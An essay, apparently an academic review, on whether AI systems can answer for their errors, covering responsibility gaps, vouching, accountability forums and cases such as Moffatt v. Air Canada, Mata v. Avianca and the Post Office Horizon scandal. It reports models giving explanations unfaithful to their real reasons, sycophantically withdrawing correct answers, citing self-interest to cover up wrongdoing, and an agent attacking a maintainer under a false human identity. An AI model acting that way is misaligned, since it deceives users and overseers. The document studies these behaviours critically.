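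Christian List suggested a more demanding comparison in 2021, between AI systems and groups that act as agents, such as companies. We can ask a company why it dismissed someone without supposing that it has feelings, and its reasons may differ from those of most of its members. Suppose a company pays a bonus only if sales rose and costs fell, and its three directors vote on each condition separately. Ann believes that both conditions hold, Ben that only sales rose, and Carla that only costs fell. Each condition gets two votes out of three, so the company pays the bonus, although Ben and Carla think it is not due. If someone asks why the company paid, the correct answer is that it judged both conditions to be met, though Ann is the only director who believes they were.

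List thinks an artificial system could in principle be fit to be held responsible, as a company can, if it could make normative judgements, had access to the information it needed for them and controlled its own actions. The comparison with companies counts against Sparrow and Flenady's appeal to expressive faces, since a company has no face, but the people in it do. A spokeswoman can understand a complaint, and the directors can be ashamed of a policy and change it. If all these people left and a program went on replying to letters, it is not obvious that the company would still be answering anyone. The comparison therefore shows that whatever answers need not be a single human being, but not that there could be an answer with no human beings involved.

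In a 2021 book, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend a different claim, that the outputs of AI systems have meanings. They start from externalism, the view that what words and thoughts are about depends partly on their history and surroundings, not only on what is in the speaker's head. If a program rates someone as a bad credit risk, its output can be about her because of the records it came from and the purpose people use it for. Sparrow and Flenady mention the book but do not try to answer it.

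If Cappelen and Dever are right, the model's reply about the roll-rim is a false statement about a mushroom, not a meaningless squawk. But the misprinted atlas also contains a false statement, about St. Louis, and nobody expects the atlas to defend it. So the model could have misrepresented the mushroom without making a mistake it can answer for.

### Cross-examination

A language model, unlike an atlas, can respond to an objection. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tested how well models defend what they have said. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly preferred solution. For each dilemma they collected the model's verdict, its reasoning beforehand and the justification it then gave the user. A judging model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the type of argument in each text and posed the standard objections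 to that type as questions. For an argument from consequences, for instance, one such question is how likely those consequences are.

The models then answered, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 separately scored each defence on whether its claims were acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion. The two judges produced 6,778 sets of scores and agreed 89.6 per cent of the time on whether a defence had failed on some point. People settled the disagreements.

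The models' average scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on at least one point in 54.8 per cent of its scored defences and Llama 3.3 in 50.6 per cent, while GPT-5.4 failed in only 1 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its own defences, but Henselmans and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 found them insufficient about as often.

Most failures came from insufficient support, and irrelevant answers were very rare. The weaker defences were about as long as the stronger ones but contained more hedging. Models seldom contradicted themselves outright and more often qualified a claim after the judge questioned it. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring cannot distinguish evasion from a reasonable concession. A bookkeeper who says "It might be 125, but I'd have to check" could be doing either.

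Henselmans and colleagues conclude that their results count against the suspicion that models only imitate moral reasoning and would fail if someone challenged the individual steps. The results are also a good reason to drop the comparison with a parrot, which cannot defend what it says. But a skilled debater can defend either side, so it would be useful to ask each model to defend the opposite verdict as well. If it did so equally well, we could infer little from the quality of its defence about why it had reached the first verdict. In other work, the same researchers found that these models do not reliably keep their moral verdicts coherent.

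The study also compared the models' reasoning before a verdict with their justifications afterwards. Each of the eight models whose reasoning the researchers could examine used a different type of argument in its justification than in its reasoning on at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Arguments from consequences made up about 8 per cent of the reasoning but 16 per cent of the justifications. The reasoning was also slightly easier to defend, though this may be partly because a model defending it had both texts to draw on. For two of the eight models, the researchers had only the provider's summary of the reasoning.

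Changing one's argument is not necessarily dishonest. If the bookkeeper has several good reasons for an entry, she may give her client the one he will understand most easily. But if she often does this, he cannot tell from her explanation how she arrived at the entry, and a reader of a model's justification has the same problem.

### Changing a model's reasons

In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) found that quite small interventions can change the reasons a model gives. They trained two versions of each of three small open models. One version was trained on rules of thumb about fairness and cheating, drawn from Reddit forums where people discuss one another's conduct, and the other on contrary rules written by GPT-5-mini. They then gave every version dilemmas such as whether to reveal that executives had interfered in a decision. Two researchers classified a sample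 of the replies by the kind of reason given, without knowing which version had produced each one.

Without special instructions, the original LLaMA-3.2-11B cited rules or professional limits in 40 per cent of the sampled replies and moral principles in another 40 per cent. The version trained on contrary rules cited self-interest in 85 per cent. One of its replies was to announce that an investigation had found nothing wrong, to avoid damage to the company's reputation.

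Instructions had as much effect as training. A system prompt (a standing instruction from whoever deploys the model) that favoured honesty and fairness made every version of LLaMA cite moral principles every time. A prompt with the opposite slant made the original version cite self-interest in 85 per cent of its replies. Training changed Qwen-3.5-9B less, and it still cited moral principles about 70 per cent of the time after learning the contrary rules. Pixtral-12B also shifted towards self-interest but often produced incoherent replies.

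These percentages come from small samples. Nguyen and colleagues classified 180 replies for each model, 20 for each of nine combinations of training and prompt, so 85 per cent means 17 replies. The contrary rules also differed from the originals in length and style, which may explain part of the effect. Nguyen and colleagues are also inconsistent about safety, treating keeping a secret as the safe choice when they describe the dilemmas but revealing it as the safe choice when they discuss the results. The study is therefore better evidence about the reasons models state than about whether their choices were safe.

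The results make it hard to say whose reasons these are. A barrister also argues for whoever hires her, but she can have her own opinion of the case, and she must answer to the court if she misleads it. It is unclear whether a model has any opinion apart from the one its current instructions produce. We could treat each combination of model and prompt as a separate speaker, but then the speaker that made an error would no longer exist once somebody edited the prompt.

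The fact that other people put the reasons there does not by itself show that they cannot belong to the model. The bookkeeper learnt her standards from teachers and employers, but she can use some of what they taught her to criticise the rest, as when she argues that her client's rule about rounding should change. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether their models could object to a prompt in this way. They call the model a "proxy actor", meaning that auditors can question its stated reasons and trace them back to the people who chose its data and instructions. They do not claim that it is a moral agent.

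### Reasons, retractions and self-reports

A model might give good reasons that played no part in producing its output. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested for this in 2023 by giving models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations did not mention the pattern. Henselmans and colleagues also cite a study from the same year which found that the written reasoning of more capable models was a less accurate account of how they reached their answers. More recent work suggests that the summaries providers now offer in place of the full reasoning can misrepresent it.

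People also misreport their reasons, and a justification invented afterwards may still show that a claim is true. But someone who wants to know whether an error will happen again needs to know its real cause. If a model cites facts about chemistry to explain why it chose answer A, when something else caused the choice, that person will check the wrong thing.

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues showed in 2023 that AI assistants often gave up correct answers when a user questioned them. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user challenges every answer, and the model withdraws half of the right ones and half of the wrong ones, or 40 correct answers and 10 incorrect ones. Four in five of the withdrawn answers were correct, the same proportion as in the original 100, so the retractions don't help the user tell which answers were wrong. A retraction is useful only if the model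 withdraws wrong answers more readily than right ones.

Some evidence suggests that models can answer for their errors. Henselmans and colleagues note that when researchers have models debate each other and assign one a false answer, that model tends to concede. The models that Sharma and colleagues tested are also several generations old, so we cannot infer from their results how often current models give way.

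Fenoglio reviews several other experiments that test whether models can report their own states. Models trained to behave in a particular way could describe that tendency when asked. In another, Jack Lindsey inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's internal activity and checked whether the model's reports about itself reflected the change. This is a stricter test than asking for an explanation, because the experimenter knows what the right report would be. Lindsey found a limited ability to report such changes, which was highly unreliable and depended on the context.

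Fenoglio argues that even a reliable ability of this kind would be only a causal link between a state and a report, with no commitment involved. He is right that reporting on a state differs from being committed to something. A car's fuel gauge reports on the car's tank without any commitment, and the bookkeeper can answer for an entry without knowing anything about her brain. But to explain the entry correctly, she needs to know that she read 57 as 47. A model with no access to what led to its outputs could only guess at such explanations.

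Suppose a later model passed all these tests: it withdrew wrong answers and defended right ones, its explanations matched what led to its outputs, and its corrections carried over to other conversations. This would be good evidence that it can take "You ought to put this right" as a reason, which the argument about debts required of anything that owes a correction. It would not satisfy Sparrow and Flenady, who hold that no amount of behaviour could establish that a machine really feels remorse. Fenoglio would still ask whether anyone had given the model a position in which it could owe something. The person who asked about the roll-rim would have to settle both questions before she could say that the model had owed her a correction, though she could rely on the correction without settling them.

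## Who answers when a machine is wrong

If the person who asked about the roll-rim ate the mushroom and fell ill, she would want more than a corrected answer. She would want someone to explain why the model had called it safe, and perhaps to pay for her treatment. If the model cannot answer for its error, she has to look for a person or a company that can. Some philosophers think there may be nobody she could fairly ask to do so.

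### The responsibility gap

The instructions for an ordinary machine largely determine who is responsible for what. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that an operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator, because the operator can learn from it what the machine will do. If a man burns down his house with a candle that burns normally, he is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, since nobody who lights a candle expects that.

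Matthias thinks people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. Sometimes nobody has such control. For example, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. We would not hold the technician responsible, and society bears the cost.

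Machines that learn make such cases more common. Suppose the vehicle steers itself, using stored pictures of the ground it has crossed and a record of how difficult each stretch was. If it falls into a hole, the operator did not steer it there. The programmer can say that the method was sensible and that the vehicle relied on what it had learnt on Mars. A machine that learns by trial and error also has to make some errors, so an error does not necessarily mean that anyone built it badly. Matthias concludes that for a growing number of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible. In 2007 Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets, saying it would be unfair to blame a programmer or a commanding officer for a choice neither could control, and senseless to punish the weapon.

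This argument is stronger for blame than for answerability. In another of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted that wait, but it knew that the lift would make errors while it learnt, so the executive can ask why nobody set a limit on waiting times. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He treats this as a separate point, but for answerability the two are closely connected. The client likewise learns more by asking the bookkeeper why she did not check the total than by asking why she dropped a digit.

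### Vouching for a machine

A person can fill the gap by vouching for the machine. On Sparrow and Flenady's account, this turns the machine's output into a claim that the person may have to defend. If a pathologist vouches for a program that looks for cancer cells in biopsies, a surgeon can rely on the program's report of cancer much as he would rely on one from the pathologist herself.

She does not need to know how the program works. Sparrow and Flenady think it can be enough that she has watched it perform reliably over time and that her peers respect her judgement. Her profession and wider society decide whether she is entitled to vouch for it, and they can change their minds later, as judges sometimes revise earlier decisions. Accuracy does not settle every question about use. If the police use a program to justify arrests in a community they have long over-policed, residents can object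 even if experts confirm that it works reliably.

Matthias anticipated an objection to vouching. One of his examples is a program for diagnosing lung cancer in rural areas with no senior pathologist. We could require an expert to verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but if an expert were always available, "nobody would need the machine in the first place".

The objection applies to vouching for each report separately, but the pathologist could vouch for the program in general. Suppose she has tested it and found it right 98 per cent of the time. Over the next 1,000 biopsies, she should expect about 20 wrong reports. If a patient who received one of them asks why his biopsy was reported as cancer, she can defend her decision to rely on the program, but she may know nothing about his biopsy beyond the program's report. Sparrow and Flenady accept that a gap remains. If she says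 only that "the machine said so", she offers what McDowell called an exculpation and does not justify the report.

But she can give a better answer than that by citing the machine's record. A record of 98 per cent can justify relying on a report that turns out to be wrong, much as the surname on the bank statement could justify the bookkeeper's false entry. Sparrow and Flenady allow for this kind of defence when they say that someone who vouches for a machine should give reasons for trusting it.

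Their other worry, which is harder to answer, is that people who want to rely on a machine may hold someone responsible for its accuracy whether or not she agreed to vouch for it or could do so. A hospital might put the pathologist's name on every report without giving her time to test the program. It would then have someone to blame, but the patients would be no closer to an explanation, and the hospital would have treated her unfairly.

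### Taking answerability

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener proposed in 2022 that people can make themselves answerable for harm an AI system causes, even after the harm has happened. He compares this to promising to help a friend move house, which creates an obligation that did not exist before. In Kiener's view, an engineer who worked on a driverless car can say that she will answer for a crash. She then owes the injured people an explanation, and may also owe them an apology and steps to prevent another crash.

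Kiener developed this idea in response to Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, who had suggested that a military commander could agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever autonomous weapons did under her command. Kiener objects that blame requires fault. If the commander is at fault, we can blame her whether or not she agreed. If she is not at fault, her agreement cannot make blame fitting, just as we cannot fittingly hate someone merely because he has declared himself hateful. Unlike blame, a demand for an explanation does not presuppose fault.

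He thinks people have this power because those who are harmed have an interest in being owed an explanation, as well as in receiving one. An injured pedestrian might learn what happened from an insurer's report, but if the engineer owes him the explanation, the pedestrian can insist on it or release her from the obligation, so he has a say in what happens next. Only people who were involved with the system can take answerability for it. If a stranger offered to answer for the crash, the pedestrian might reasonably feel insulted.

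One objection is that people can decline to take answerability. The engineer may want to help, but her employer's lawyers may tell her to say nothing. Kiener admits that his proposal may only narrow the gap. He adds that taking answerability can be a duty when the harm is severe and nobody else could meaningfully take it, and that employers could make it a condition of certain jobs. But if the engineer already has a duty to come forward, the pedestrian can ask why she has not, so the engineer is answerable for her silence before she has taken answerability for anything.

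It is also unclear what reasons she could give. If the car swerved without warning, she may be able to explain the cause, but she cannot give reasons for the swerve, because she did not swerve. She can explain why she thought the car was ready for the road and what tests she ran, but in practice she would then be answering for her own conduct, as the manufacturer of the lift would.

In later work with Kiener, Baum and colleagues imagine a case in which someone is answerable without volunteering to be. The head of a research group lets an AI agent handle her correspondence, and it exposes a confidential draft, though nothing in its earlier behaviour suggested it would. Even if she gave it good instructions and regularly checked what it did, they consider her answerable, because her role required her to guard against such leaks. They call this strict moral answerability, since it does not depend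 on fault. She can reply that her precautions were good, and if that is true, nobody should blame her.

Shoemaker objects to strict answerability on the grounds that people can answer for something only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Someone who delegates her correspondence has no such opportunity when a leak is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues reply that she had one earlier, when she could have taken precautions against leaks in general. Their reply is convincing for leaks, because anyone who delegates correspondence knows that a message may go astray, but less so for a type of harm that nobody had thought of, because she could not have taken precautions against it.

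The company that provided the agent may be answerable too, for example if the agent ignored clear instructions. Baum and colleagues hold that the head of the group and the company would then both be fully answerable, and that neither one's responsibility would reduce the other's. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, accordingly argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. But the person who wrote the leaked draft may find it hard to tell an abundance from a gap if the head of the group refers her to the company and the company refers her back. Baum and colleagues regard this as a problem of deciding whom to ask first. It is easier to solve than a true gap, but someone needs the authority to solve it.

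### What a machine can do before a forum

Institutions can provide that authority. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, calls the body that asks the questions a forum. An agent is accountable to a forum if the forum can request information about what the agent did, discuss it with the agent and impose sanctions. Magna Carta set up such a forum in England in 1215. Any four of 25 elected barons could bring a complaint to the king, and if he did not put the matter right, the barons could use force against him.

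Kun describes the process as a chain of steps, each with some probability of leading to another. Someone delegates a task to an AI system. The forum asks for an explanation, receives a response, discusses it and reaches a judgement, though it may first ask for more information. A sanction may follow, and then a change to the system. Kun makes the change a separate step because he thinks the purpose of accountability is to improve future behaviour.

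A machine can take part in several of these steps, but each of them also needs people.

| Step | What a machine can contribute | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Records of what it did, and a statement of its reasons | Check that the statement matches the records |
| Discussion | Replies to objections | Explain why they built or used the system |
| Judgement | A comparison of the evidence with a stated rule | Decide the case and give the decision authority |
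| Sanction | Little, since operators can restrict or delete it but we do not know that it would lose anything | Pay compensation, or accept the loss of a licence |
| Change | Different behaviour after new training or instructions | Make the change and confirm that it works |

Kun says there is no accountability without sanctions. By that standard, a language model is not accountable even if it can defend its claims in discussion, though the company that runs it may be. He adds that current systems often fail at the earlier steps. Their workings are obscure even to professionals, and because some bots pretend to be human, a forum may be wrong about whom it is questioning.

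Cranefield and Oren (2026) want software agents to take a larger part in accountability. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, they ask what such agents would need in order to give accounts of their actions to people or other programs, and to demand accounts in return. An agent designed to avoid penalties would put more effort into tasks it had to account for. If it failed, it could point out mitigating circumstances, and the agent it answered to might send it a better plan. Cranefield and Oren set out open research problems and sketch some initial solutions.

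They also discuss an account of public services that lists remedies other than sanctions, including correcting the error, compensating the people it harmed and preventing a repeat. Suppose a program books a warehouse slot for the wrong day, and the program that schedules the lorries asks why. The first program can report that its calendar was out of date, book the right day and check the calendar before its next booking. It can do this whether or not it minds having been wrong. We saw with the two-year-old and her brother's tower that correcting an error may require less than giving reasons for it. The program can't pay compensation, though, because it has no money of its own.

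### The airline, the lawyers and the Post Office

Courts have had to decide who should answer for a machine's errors without settling what machines are. One example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights. The chatbot suggested he could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare after booking. Its reply linked to a page that contradicted this, according to DWW's *BC tribunal finds Air Canada liable for inaccurate advice*. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied for a partial refund. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had been misleading but refused to pay, according to Foster and Company's *Moffatt v. Air Canada*.

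Moffatt claimed $880. Air Canada argued that he had not followed the proper procedure. Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability* quotes the tribunal member as writing that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". He rejected that suggestion. Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man* reports that he awarded Moffatt $650.88 for negligent misrepresentation, because the airline owed its customers a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

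The chatbot misrepresented the policy, but the mistake was Air Canada's, because by putting the chatbot on its website to advise customers, the airline had in effect vouched for what it told them. Air Canada was also the right party to answer for the mistake, since it could correct the advice and pay for the consequences. Moffatt might have avoided the loss by reading the linked page, but he had no particular reason to suspect that one part of the website was wrong about another. Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care, so the decision did not make it liable for every false statement its chatbot might produce. It might have defended itself by showing how it had tested the chatbot.

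In *Mata v. Avianca*, the case of the invented court decisions, the judge had to deal with two lawyers from one firm. Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for the research. Reed Smith's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* reports that Schwartz was not admitted to practise in the federal court, so Peter LoDuca put his own name to the case there while Schwartz kept writing the briefs. LoDuca was therefore vouching for Schwartz, who was relying on ChatGPT.

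The judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* says that lawyers properly get help from junior colleagues, students and databases, and that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper. But the rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file. The ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that the judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. They also had to write to each judge whom ChatGPT had falsely credited with one of its six invented opinions.

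ChatGPT's output misrepresented the law, and the lawyers made at least two mistakes of their own: they filed the brief without checking that the cases existed, and they stood by the cases after the airline's lawyers had questioned them. Their replies made matters worse. Schwartz told the court that ChatGPT had been a "supplement" to his research, which the judge found to be untrue, according to Legal Dive. An early admission would have been much like the bookkeeper's "I forgot to carry the one". The judge was right to question the lawyers, because ChatGPT could not have explained why they had not looked up the cases, and its output had already included false assurances that the cases were real.

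The Post Office Horizon prosecutions show the harm a forum can do by questioning the wrong people. Horizon was accounting software that the British Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. Faults in it sometimes made a branch appear short of money. The Post Office demanded that the subpostmasters who ran the branches explain the shortfalls and repay them, and it prosecuted hundreds of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant, after Horizon showed a shortfall of about £74,000.

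The subpostmasters could deny taking the money, but they could not examine the software. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of its faults. Fujitsu supplied the software, Horizon, and its staff could alter branch accounts remotely. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had treated a shortfall in Horizon's figures as a proven loss and left the accused to prove that no loss had occurred.

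Some of the original errors were design faults, for which programmers could answer. But Horizon's false totals led to false accusations only because people at the Post Office insisted that the software was reliable and withheld evidence that it was not. They vouched for it without accepting the duty to defend it against challenges. Instead, the Post Office demanded answers from the subpostmasters, who had the least control over it. A public inquiry later questioned executives, lawyers and engineers, who had enough control to answer for Horizon and could have answered the subpostmasters' questions years earlier.

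### An agent without an operator

In these three cases, the people who should have answered could at least be identified. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent run by a person nobody could identify. The agent, which ran on the open-source agent software OpenClaw, proposed a change to a shared software project. When a volunteer who looked after the project rejected the change, the agent attacked him. It had been operating under an invented human identity, and it was the only party the volunteer could name.

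Holding someone accountable for a machine's error can be difficult if, for example, too many people contributed to the system or the company that profits from it denies responsibility for the harm. Researchers usually treat such difficulties as obstacles that better standards or audits could remove. Nguyen and colleagues argue that accountability is impossible under some arrangements, however hard people try, because nobody involved can fill the role of the one who answers. They compare this role to a company director's, which a person can hold only by appointment.

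They identified 20 conditions of this kind from 15 published papers and interviews with 27 AI professionals, and turned each into a question. The conditions include systems too obscure to explain and actors that cannot bear consequences. They then applied the questions to OpenClaw, using its documentation, a report of the incident and a security analysis, and found 17 of the conditions. This describes one case in detail and does not measure how common such arrangements are.

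"Impossible" is also a strong word for what they show. They say that no effort can achieve accountability under the current arrangement, but that people may be able to change it. If the project had accepted contributions only from agents with a named operator, the volunteer would have had someone to ask. The agent behaved badly by the project's standards, and whoever ran it may have been careless or worse. But the volunteer's difficulty was not knowing who the operator was, which differs from the difficulty Matthias described. The operator might have had plenty of control over the agent, and we cannot find out without identifying them.

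### How people react to a machine's errors

Institutions also respond to public pressure, and people react differently to errors by machines and by other people. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey ran five experiments in which people made forecasts, such as how well MBA students would do. A statistical model was more accurate, and in the experiments about students, the participants' forecasts contained 15 to 29 per cent more error than the model's. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had also seen it outperform a person.

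Later experiments qualified this result. In 2018 the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019 that people do not distrust algorithms from the start. In one of their experiments, about 200 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then received advice. They moved their guesses about 45 per cent of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, but only about 30 per cent if they thought it came from other people. Seeing a machine make mistakes therefore seems to be what puts people off.

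In the eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2022), Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found that people were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, mainly because they were less inclined to think the algorithm was prejudiced. Participants included technology workers as well as members of the public. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible, or to find it legally liable, when an algorithm had discriminated.

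These findings are compatible, because people can stop relying on a thermometer without resenting it. It may also be reasonable to feel less outrage when nobody meant to discriminate. But the algorithm's lack of prejudice does not show that the company chose it carefully. Air Canada had to pay although nobody suggested that its chatbot meant to mislead. If people overlook this, a company can escape some of the blame for a discriminatory decision by letting software make it. Participants in these studies judged cases that did not affect them, and a woman turned down for a job in this way might react more strongly. She could still ask the company how it tested the algorithm and whether it would now consider her application properly.
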